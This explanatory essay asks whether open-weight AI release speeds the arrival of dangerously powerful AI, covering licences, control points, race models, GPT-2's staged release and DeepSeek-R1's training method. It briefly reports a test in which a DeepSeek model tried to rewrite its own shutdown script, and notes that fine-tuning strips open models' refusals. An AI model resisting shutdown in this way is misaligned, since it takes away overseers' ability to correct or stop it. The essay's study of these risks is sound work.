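# Does open-source AI speed up the arrival of dangerously powerful AI, and do licences matter?

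## What open release means and how it could affect AI risk

Open release means publishing an AI system, or parts of it, so that anyone can download, run and change it without asking permission. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly keep their strongest models on their own computers and sell access to them. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies publish models that anyone can copy, as do a few universities and non-profits.

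Open release is more than a business question because some people fear a "machine revolution", in which AI systems come to do most intellectual work better than people, and people may lose control of them. AI research is intellectual work, so such systems could build more capable successors, which could build better ones again. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and each round would leave people less time to notice that something had gone wrong. People disagree about how near this loop is. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, says progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, hold its pace or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI begins to speed up AI research.

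Open release could increase AI risk in two ways. Published work may help everyone, including the leading companies, build the next system sooner. And once thousands of people have copied a model, nobody can switch it off, as a company could if the model ran only on its own machines. Defenders of open release reply that it mostly spreads abilities that already exist, lets many more people look for faults, and keeps a few companies from holding all the power. Much of this depends on exactly what a developer publishes.

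### What a developer can publish

A present-day AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program processes an enormous amount of text or other data and adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Anyone who has the finished weights, a fairly short program to run them and enough hardware can use the model.

A research paper gives a stranger much less than that, only a method that a skilled team with its own chips can try to repeat. Papers can still matter a great deal. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came out of published research, as James Landay, a director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, pointed out in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026). Training code saves a team trying to repeat the method some engineering work. Training data lets outsiders check what went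 into the model and, together with the code and a great many chips, build something close to it from scratch.

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download them without paying the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model. They can then run the model privately and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of their own data to change its behaviour. Agent software is the program around a model that lets it use a browser, edit files or carry out a long task in steps. It is useless without a model, but it makes any model more useful, open or closed.

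The word "open" covers very different kinds of release. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), called the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy and argued that the benefits and risks depend on which combination of parts a developer makes public.

### The steps from private to fully open

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ordered the options for releasing a model from most closed to most open. The most closed is a private model, which outsiders may not even know exists. The next is hosted access, where people type into an app or website, followed by access through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Some companies also let customers fine-tune the model through the API without giving them the weights. The next option is to let people download the weights, and the most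 open is to publish everything, including the data and code.

A developer can vet users at several of these steps, admitting only known researchers or companies. The researcher Toby Shevlane uses the term *structured access* for supplying a model's abilities through an interface that the developer controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises this as letting the developer enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. Vetting is much less effective for downloads because a vetted person can pass the file on, though Solaiman thought it still had some value as a barrier.

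Developers can also release a model gradually. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and studied possible harms in the meantime. In 2022, Stability AI tried a gradual release of its image generator Stable Diffusion, starting with a hosted version, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

### Open source and open weights

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the established definition of "open source" for software, has written a counterpart for AI. Under this definition, everyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make this possible, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

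Developers may keep the training data private if they cannot share them. In its commentary on *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Initiative argues that training data are not equivalent to source code, because researchers do not necessarily need them to modify a finished model. Landay's institute asks for somewhat more, either the data or a thoroughly documented account that outsiders can audit.

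Most models that newspapers call open source meet neither standard. They are *open-weight* models, which means that anyone can download and modify the weights, but the developer withholds the data and usually the training code. OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for organisations that manage open-source software, listed OLMo, from a non-profit institute in Seattle, among its examples of open-source AI. It listed Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral among the systems that fall short. Landay calls open weights alone "open distribution".

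The distinction matters a lot for science but less for misuse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argued that access to the weights is what lets people repurpose a model, whatever else the developer withholds. People can remove a model's refusals without its training data, though they would need that data to build the next model.

A licence sets the legal terms on which others may use, change and pass on the published files. A permissive licence such as MIT allows nearly anything if the copyright notice stays attached. A copyleft licence such as the GPL also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same terms, source code included. The Open Source Initiative accepts both kinds. A use-restricted licence forbids particular uses or users, so it fails the "any purpose" test, though the wording of actual AI licences varies a lot. Such a restriction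 deters people who fear a lawsuit, but it changes nothing in the file itself. Özcan and colleagues gave the example of Meta, whose models Chinese researchers allegedly adapted for military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

### Where someone can still intervene

A government or a company can stop, limit or at least observe what happens at several points between the factory that makes AI chips and the person who types a request. These points come in a rough order, and publishing a model's weights affects some more than others.

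| Control point | What someone can do there | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Limit who can buy enough of them for a large training run | Continues for new models; only hardware needs limit who runs this one |
| Training run | Delay it, test along the way, stop it | Too late for this model; continues for its successors |
| Custody of the weights | Guard the file against theft and leaks | Ends |
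| Access | Vet, refuse or ban users | Ends |
| Monitoring of use | Keep logs, cap the number of requests, spot misuse | Ends, except for people who use somebody's hosted copy |
| Correction | Repair a fault for all users at once | Ends as a power; the developer can only offer an update |
| Withdrawal | Switch the model off | Ends; websites can delete their copies, but private copies remain |

The first two points still hold because they concern models that do not exist yet. Toner observed in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that export controls on chips are useless against a person with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic against clusters of hundreds of thousands. Companies can also delay a training run. According to the Chinese business press article *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model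 from November 2026 to January 2027 on safety grounds, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

The US government forced a withdrawal on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that the company had to disable both models for every customer. Mitchell's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (2026) said this was because the company could not check nationalities in real time, and reported on 2 July that the government had lifted the controls. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which the legal publication Lawfare described as the market's reply. No government could have recalled GLM-5.2 in the same way. Khawam's *How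 Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) concluded that export controls can still work on open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

The episode also supports the other side. Landay saw the shutdown as a preview of how quickly a government could make access to closed AI a bargaining chip, leaving the people who rely on it caught in the dispute. A control point gives power to whoever holds it, so whether losing it is dangerous or welcome depends partly on who held it.

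A closed model can also lose some of its control points if its weights are stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cited research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief would have the weights of a stronger model than any released openly, perhaps without anyone else knowing.

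### What society gains and what it risks

Bengio and colleagues describe the general benefits and risks of open weights. Open weights let people who could never pay for training study and build on capable models, for instance by adapting them to minority languages or medical note-taking. Users can run a model on their own machines, so sensitive data stay on site. More researchers can look for flaws, which makes them more likely to be found but doesn't guarantee it.

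However, users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards far more easily than a closed model's, by fine-tuning it or deleting the code that blocks harmful uses, and no provider monitors what they do with it. Attackers can also practise on an open model to find weaknesses that similar closed models share. Products that other companies build on the model inherit its faults. Finally, a developer can't take back a published model the way it can withdraw a product launched by mistake.

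Bengio and colleagues use the term *marginal risk* for the extra danger that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is a sensible way to judge a release, but they point out that a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one.

DeepSeek's rules for its own releases face this difficulty. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the company published a policy requiring one approval for a model's hosted service and a separate one for open weights. The Chinese news site 观察者网 gave the details in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). DeepSeek would test every candidate for open release without the filters of its hosted service, because those filters are not released with the weights. A model weaker than the best existing open-weight model could be released after routine assessment.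 One that matched or beat it would need further analysis, and one that had reached the closed frontier in a dangerous field would stay closed unless DeepSeek could document an ample safety margin. The bar for routine release therefore rises whenever anybody publishes a stronger open-weight model. By 4 December the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website.

A hosting provider's safeguards can greatly reduce unsafe behaviour. In a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the safeguards and in 12% with them.

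### Three claims about speed and control

People who say that open release "accelerates" dangerous AI may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often does not support another.

The *frontier claim* is that open release brings forward the date when the world's most capable system reaches a given ability. For this to be true, open release must give the leading developers a method or tool they would otherwise have lacked, or a rival close enough to make them hurry. They learn little from the weights of a model that trails theirs, but they might learn a lot from a paper with a new idea. Open release could even delay that date if free models took away the revenue that pays for frontier training.

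The *lag claim* is that open release shortens the time between the first closed model with an ability and the first open-weight model with the same ability, because developers who are behind can build on each other's published work.

The *control claim* is that publication, whenever it happens, removes the means of intervention listed in the lower part of the table.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that a closed model learns to break into an ordinary water company's control system without human help in month 0, and that an open-weight model can do the same in month 6. Six months is a realistic gap. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cited a British government estimate of four to seven months for cyber abilities. Now suppose that developers publish more of their work than they did in this baseline. The shifts of three and four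 months below are also invented.

| | Closed model has the ability | Open-weight model has it | What changes for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Month 0 | Month 6 | Six months in which the closed developer can refuse requests, ban users and correct faults |
| Frontier claim holds | Month −3 | Month 3 | Still six months between the two, but all of it comes three months sooner |
| Lag claim holds | Month 0 | Month 2 | Two months between the two |
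| Control claim holds | Month 0 | Month 6 | The same six months; from month 6, no one can correct or withdraw the open copies |

Toner calls the interval between the two dates an *adaptation buffer*, a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. The water companies could use it to repair their systems, perhaps with the closed model's help. If the lag claim is right, they lose most of that period. If the frontier claim is right, they keep it, but everything that had to be ready beforehand, such as laws or better methods of controlling AI, is needed three months earlier. The control claim matters later. If somebody finds a technique in month 9 that makes existing models much better at hacking, the closed developer can respond for all its users within days, but the open copies stay as they are, for attackers and defenders alike.

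Keeping the weights private would not preserve the baseline for ever, either. Toner's main objection to permanent restriction is that the cost of reproducing a given ability falls steeply after someone first reaches it. An ability that at first requires a world-class computing cluster often needs only a good gaming chip a couple of years later. For a fixed ability like the one in the example, secrecy delays access, and the value of the delay depends on what people do with it.

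Toner confined this argument to misuse by people and was much less hopeful about adaptation to machines that escape control. The three claims differ in how much they matter to that second risk. If the ability is AI research itself, the closed model acquires it first, and the loop of self-improvement could begin inside one company before any open model catches up. Open release would then hasten the machine revolution only if the frontier claim is true. But if the company noticed the danger and kept its own system under control, an open model with the same ability could six months later be run by people who might not control it, and nobody could withdraw it by then.

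## OpenAI's founding promise of openness and the theory it prompted

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research group. Donors including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Peter Thiel committed $1 billion. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. The promise was fairly loose, since it did not oblige researchers to publish and set no licence terms.

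Altman, who chaired the group with Musk, went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, promising that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, even if it surpassed human intelligence. People who adapted the work could keep their changes to themselves, which in licence terms is permissive rather than copyleft. Levy asked whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI far more powerful than the rest.

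The founders also had Google in mind as a rival. In a May 2015 email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first.

### Alexander's objection and Sutskever's answer

Six days after the announcement, the blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a group of people in 1920 who want to prevent any one country from monopolising the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from a Model T engine and post the instructions to every household, but a builder who makes a small mistake blows up the hemisphere.

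Alexander then described a race between two developers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and is willing to spend years testing it. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race, and the only hope is that the best researchers join Dr. Good and get well ahead. If Dr. Good publishes everything, that lead disappears, because Dr. Amoral can download the plans, run them on a supercomputer and skip the tests, so the least careful developer determines how soon the AI is running.

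This is a version of the frontier claim. Dr. Good learns nothing from the publication, but the first superhuman AI still arrives sooner because someone less patient can now finish the work Dr. Good was holding back.

Alexander's argument rests on two stated assumptions. One is a *hard takeoff*, a jump from roughly animal-level to far beyond human ability within weeks or months, which would leave no time for many people's AIs to balance one another. The other is that AI is hard to control and does not simply do what its owner wants. Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made most sense if progress was slow and control was easy. But he thought the benefit was small even then, because governments break up monopolies and competitors undercut them. He also thought a world run by Google much better than no human world at all. That comparison is a little too easy, because it assumes that Google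 could control its AI, when he doubted that anyone else could.

The essay reached OpenAI's founders within weeks. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk a link to it and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Musk passed the message on, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered the same day. Sutskever wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as the group got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He added that sharing the science was the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

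About three weeks after the public promise, at least two of the founders privately agreed that it would expire. OpenAI (2024) published part of this exchange in response to a lawsuit from Musk, who had left in 2018. A fuller version of the email chain, in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), shows that Sutskever was responding to Alexander's essay. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

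### Bostrom's analysis of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had shaped Alexander's worries, examined the question at greater length in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He mostly used "openness" to mean promptly putting source code into the public domain and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. He also considered openness about data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He did not list trained weights, which dominate the argument today, separately.

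In the short term, openness lets more people use techniques that already exist. Bostrom expected this effect to be good but small, because developers already published so much.

Over a longer period, openness also affects how much new research people do. A company that cannot keep an idea to itself earns less from it and may invest less. But open research avoids duplicated work, and companies can benefit from publishing. As Sutskever argued, it helps them recruit, because the best young researchers want to build a reputation and prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom concluded that a law or custom requiring everyone to be more open could speed up progress or slow it down. A single laboratory that chose to be more open would probably speed it up, especially if it published theory rather than finished products.

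Bostrom asked how openness would affect two problems in the long term. The control problem is how to make an advanced AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who hold such an AI to use it for the common good.

Faster progress would leave less time to solve the control problem. Safety researchers already publish most of their work, so they would gain less from a general move towards openness than other AI researchers would. Even so, Bostrom gave relatively little weight to this simplest form of the frontier claim, because he expected a little more openness to have at most a modest effect on the speed of progress.

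Bostrom was much more worried that openness would make the race closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them get near the front at about the same time. A leader with rivals close behind cannot pause to finish its safety work, or accept a safety measure that makes its system less effective, without giving up the lead. Bostrom's example was a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which a developer could accept for a while only if it were far ahead.

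The same closeness makes monopoly less likely, because nobody gets far enough ahead to keep the benefits to themselves. Altman and Musk wanted this, and Bostrom agreed that openness would help bring it about, but he doubted that it would make the world safer. If some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, each additional holder of advanced AI is one more who might use it, and agreement is harder to reach among many holders.

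Bostrom also questioned Altman's idea that many AIs would keep one another in check. Competition among modern humans did not protect the other human species that once lived alongside them. Open development could even weaken the check. If many laboratories build on the same published code, their systems may share a flaw and fail together.

Bostrom thought the best argument for openness was that it lets outsiders help. Developers learn sooner whether their system works than whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety. Outsiders, who have less money at stake, may correct that optimism. But his conclusions about each kind of openness show that much of this benefit is possible without developers publishing everything.

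| What the developer is open about | Bostrom's conclusion | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good early on, risky in the final stages | Spreads useful techniques, but later leaves the leader no room to slow down |
| Data | No separate conclusion | Unequal data would be one of the few things still separating rivals with the same algorithms |
| Safety methods | Clearly good, if little else leaks out with them | Everyone can use them, and outsiders can improve them |
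| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Governments and the public can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals and governance | Generally good | Rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to cut corners |

The first row suggests that a laboratory could compromise by publishing freely while advanced AI is far off and stopping when it gets close. Sutskever had proposed much the same thing. Bostrom saw some sense in it, since early ideas would have spread anyway by the time they mattered. But a laboratory that can close whenever it likes can't reliably promise to share advanced AI, so the plan loses one of the main reasons for being open.

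### A mathematical model of the race

Bostrom's worry about close races had a mathematical basis in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

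Three numbers describe the situation:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *μ* is the importance of skill. Each team's capability falls at random between 0 and *μ*, so when *μ* is small, a team gains a lot by skimping on safety.
- *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds. At *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than seeing a rival win, so it expects to gain *εse*/*μ*. The cost is a slightly greater chance of disaster, which matters only if the team was going to win anyway, and it had a 1/*n* chance of that. The expected cost is therefore *ε*/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

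*s* = *μ* / (*en*), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

When there are more teams, each is less likely to win, and only the winner's carelessness matters. Cutting corners still helps each team as much as before, so every team does it more.

The result depends on what the teams know about each other's capabilities. If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap between the two best, *Δ*, matters. The runner-up can win only by keeping its safety level at least *Δ* below the leader's, and at some point winning is no longer worth the extra danger. The leader can therefore be as safe as *Δ*/*e* without losing. A leader that is only slightly ahead has to be reckless, and the average gap shrinks as more teams join. When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the risks.

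The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The safest of the three cases is always the one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. It can lower it if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the best team is then unlikely to be weak enough to take risks. At *μ* = 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

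Openness could affect all of these numbers. Published code may bring in more teams, and published results let teams see how they compare. Shared methods also narrow the differences in skill, which amounts to a smaller *μ*. These effects mostly raise the danger, but Armstrong and colleagues also listed sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity. With five ignorant teams, halving enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. If openness also halves *μ*, the chance goes back up to 60%. Whether openness is dangerous in this model therefore depends on the size of each effect.

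Some of the model's assumptions are also doubtful. It treats the first AI as decisive, so later teams can't cause a disaster. That fits a hard takeoff much better than a long period in which several companies have similar systems. It assumes that every precaution slows a team down, although some safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. It also assumes that teams judge the risks correctly and care about them, whereas a real team may be reckless because it thinks its system is safe. Teams in the model can't share safety methods or sign agreements, and they face no regulator. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that the model was simple and suggested several refinements, such as letting enmity vary between teams. The model is best read as an explanation of why sensible people might neglect safety in a close race, not as a source of actual probabilities.

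The model also suggests that joining a race to make it safer can backfire. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that OpenAI gave DeepMind more reason to hurry once people saw the two as close competitors, and that sharing its results made it easier for others to join the race.

### Eight months of safety work

To illustrate the argument about lead time, suppose a company has a new system working but needs eight more months to make it safe. The company could not have done this work earlier, because the work depends on how the finished system behaves.

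If the nearest rival is twelve months behind, the company can finish all the work and still be four months ahead. It could use those four months to run the system slowly under close supervision, or to negotiate with the rival.

If the rival is only four months behind, the company will have done half of its safety work when the rival catches up. It can then launch a half-tested system, carry on and hope that the rival doesn't launch first, or ask the rival to wait. Even if the rival agrees to wait, the rival may need eight months of safety work of its own, so the company has a good reason to share what it has learned about controlling the system. In this case, openness about safety methods helps both of them, as Bostrom thought it would.

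Getting every rival to wait becomes much harder as their number grows. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of agreeing and keeping its word, the chance that all of them wait falls from 90% with one rival to about 35% with ten. Bostrom argued similarly that a large enough group will probably include somebody willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

Whether open release cuts a twelve-month lead to four months depends on where the lead came from. Publishing a clever idea could almost immediately wipe out a lead that rested on it, but would do much less to shorten a lead that came from owning far more chips. The nearest rival also matters. An open-weight model six months behind the leader doesn't shorten the lead if a closed competitor is only two months behind. Open release shortens the lead only when it helps the closest rival or makes someone else the closest.

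### GPT-2, the first test

OpenAI first held back a major model, GPT-2, in February 2019. The language model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue a piece of writing coherently for a page or more. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset, but it released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model.

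OpenAI's stated concern was that people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. It did not suggest that GPT-2 might escape control or that publishing it would speed up a race. But it quoted its 2018 charter, which said that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing in the future, and presented the decision as an early example of this. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong.

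*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described academic language researchers' response to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 as largely negative. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get media attention. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded a gradual release but questioned the fanfare. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, said that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

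OpenAI released a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in May 2019, a 774-million version in August and the full model in November. At each stage it considered how easily others could already build something similar. DeepSeek's 2026 policy uses a similar test, comparing a new model with the best existing open one.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version more than five times as large. Several groups followed OpenAI's example and held back their largest models, but others refused. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced a replication and planned to release it in defiance of OpenAI. Later in August, four researchers at Brown University published the weights of a full-size copy, so OpenAI's delay kept a model of this size out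 of public hands for about six months. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that the delay only worked if such models were hard to replicate.

OpenAI and its partners used the time to study the risks. In a Cornell University survey, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, so releasing the largest one seemed to add little risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but it had estimated that practical use would require at least 99.9% accuracy.

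OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full GPT-2 model. This does not show that the delay prevented harm, because GPT-2 may have been too weak and unreliable to be worth misusing, as the critics had said. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that determined people could build such a model without its help.

For the three claims about speed and control, the method OpenAI published matters more than the weights it withheld. The paper explained the method in February, and within six months others had used it to match the model and go beyond it. OpenAI had written in its announcement that the techniques were so central to AI research that nobody could control them without slowing the whole field. Withholding the weights delayed public access to one model but did little to slow competitors. OpenAI kept the weights of its later flagship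 models private, and returned to open-weight language models only in 2025, with gpt-oss.

### What the early argument missed about computing power

In 2015 Alexander imagined that the hard part of AI was finding a few basic principles. After that, he suggested, someone could reach human intelligence by simulating enough neurons, and superintelligence by simulating ten times as many.

This guess was better than it may sound, because GPT-2 was a direct enlargement of OpenAI's previous model, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. But the essay left out the cost of each tenfold increase.

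In early 2017, while building an AI to play the video game *Dota*, OpenAI realised that it would need billions of dollars' worth of computing power. An email published by OpenAI shows that Sutskever told Musk that July that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially. The non-profit had announced $1 billion in funding, but it raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from other donors. Its leaders decided that they needed a for-profit company to raise the rest. A company that has to repay investors has a commercial reason to keep its best models private, whatever it thinks about safety.

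Hibbard (2016) saw the problem with Alexander's argument early. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, he replied that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources. He was more afraid of secret projects big enough to afford them than of careless people downloading the code.

Alexander accepted a similar correction ten years later. At the end of *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), an essay about whether AI safety advocates should fight open-weight AI, he explained that he and others had objected to OpenAI's plan before they knew about "compute, training, or scaling". They had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone with a copy to become a frontier laboratory. Instead, he wrote, people can use an open-weight model but cannot improve on it, which he found less frightening.

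The correction is mostly right, but its last part is overstated. People can fine-tune an open-weight model for their own purposes, and a company with enough chips can use published weights and methods to help build a better one. Even in the original story, Dr. Amoral owned a supercomputer, and Sutskever, in summarising it, mentioned someone with an "overwhelming amount of hardware". The need for computing power greatly reduces the number of people who could act as Dr. Amoral does in the story, but a careless company or government that already has the machines still could.

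In the race model, this means openness adds far fewer teams than Alexander feared. It can still narrow the gap between existing teams, which is enough to put pressure on a leading team that wants to pause. The correction also doesn't address misuse of a finished model, because running a model takes much less hardware than training it.

Bostrom left open whether ideas or hardware would be the bottleneck, and thought the answer would decide who gained from openness. If ideas were scarce, a small group with one final insight could use everyone else's published work to win. If hardware was scarce, free algorithms would mainly help those who could afford the machines, such as governments and rich companies. Frontier training is now so expensive that the world looks much more like his second case. That makes OpenAI's original hope of spreading AI evenly harder to achieve, since giving away the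 software does not give anyone the computers.

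## DeepSeek-R1: what happened after a reasoning method was published

OpenAI published GPT-2's method in 2019 but held back the full model's weights, and other groups matched the model within six months. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published both the method and the weights of a much stronger model, R1. R1 is a *reasoning model*, which means it writes out its working at length before it answers. This makes it far better at mathematics and programming than a model that answers straight away.

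OpenAI introduced the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It said that o1 had learned by large-scale trial and error and did better when it worked longer on a problem, but it kept the training method private and hid o1's unedited reasoning from users. R1 is therefore a good test of the frontier claim and the lag claim.

### What DeepSeek published

In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) described R1's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1". It released the weights under the permissive MIT licence and invited people to sell products based on R1 and to distil it, which means training another model on R1's outputs. The company also published six smaller models it had distilled from R1, and explained its method in a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

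DeepSeek kept the training data private. According to OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1*, an entry in a database that grades the openness of AI models, the company disclosed little about the main dataset beyond its size, 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and its languages, Chinese and English. R1 is therefore an open-weight model and does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, no matter how permissive its licence is.

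*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025. By then people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. According to the new version, turning DeepSeek's existing base model, DeepSeek-V3, into R1 cost $294,000. The base model itself had cost about $6 million. Both figures cover only the training runs, not the earlier research. Because DeepSeek had also published the base model's weights, another team could start from those weights and avoid about 95% of the combined cost.

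DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged in the paper that further fine-tuning could weaken a public model's safeguards. They rated R1's safety as moderate on its own and better with a hosted service's risk controls added.

### How the method works

In reinforcement learning, a model's outputs are scored, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers had often trained language models this way with PPO, a method that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO needs a second network, usually about as big as the model, to predict a half-finished answer's final score. This second network takes a lot of memory and computation, and accurate prediction is hard when the only score comes at the end.

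DeepSeek's method, *group relative policy optimisation* or GRPO, does not use the second network. The model answers each question several times, and GRPO judges each answer against their average score. DeepSeek had introduced GRPO in a paper on models for mathematics in early 2024, months before OpenAI unveiled o1. R1 was new in how far the company got by applying GRPO to a large base model.

DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. Each round of training had four steps:

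1. The model received 32 questions with checkable answers and wrote 16 attempts at each.
2. A program scored every attempt. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming it ran the code against prepared tests. Attempts also earned a reward for putting the working and the answer in the right places.
3. The program compared each attempt's score with the others in its group of 16.
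4. The training software adjusted the weights so that the model became more likely to write the better attempts and less likely to write the worse ones.

The comparison in the third step gives each attempt an *advantage*:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*. The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards are spread.

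Suppose a model makes four attempts at one problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each right answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

The same formula gives different values when the problem is harder or easier for the model:

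| Right answers out of four | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success therefore counts more than a common one. When all four attempts are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from them. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains that programmers add a tiny number to the standard deviation because the formula would otherwise divide zero by zero in these cases. The method works best on questions that the model sometimes gets right.

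Two restraints keep the training stable. The first limits how much a single update can gain from making a word more or less likely. The second penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

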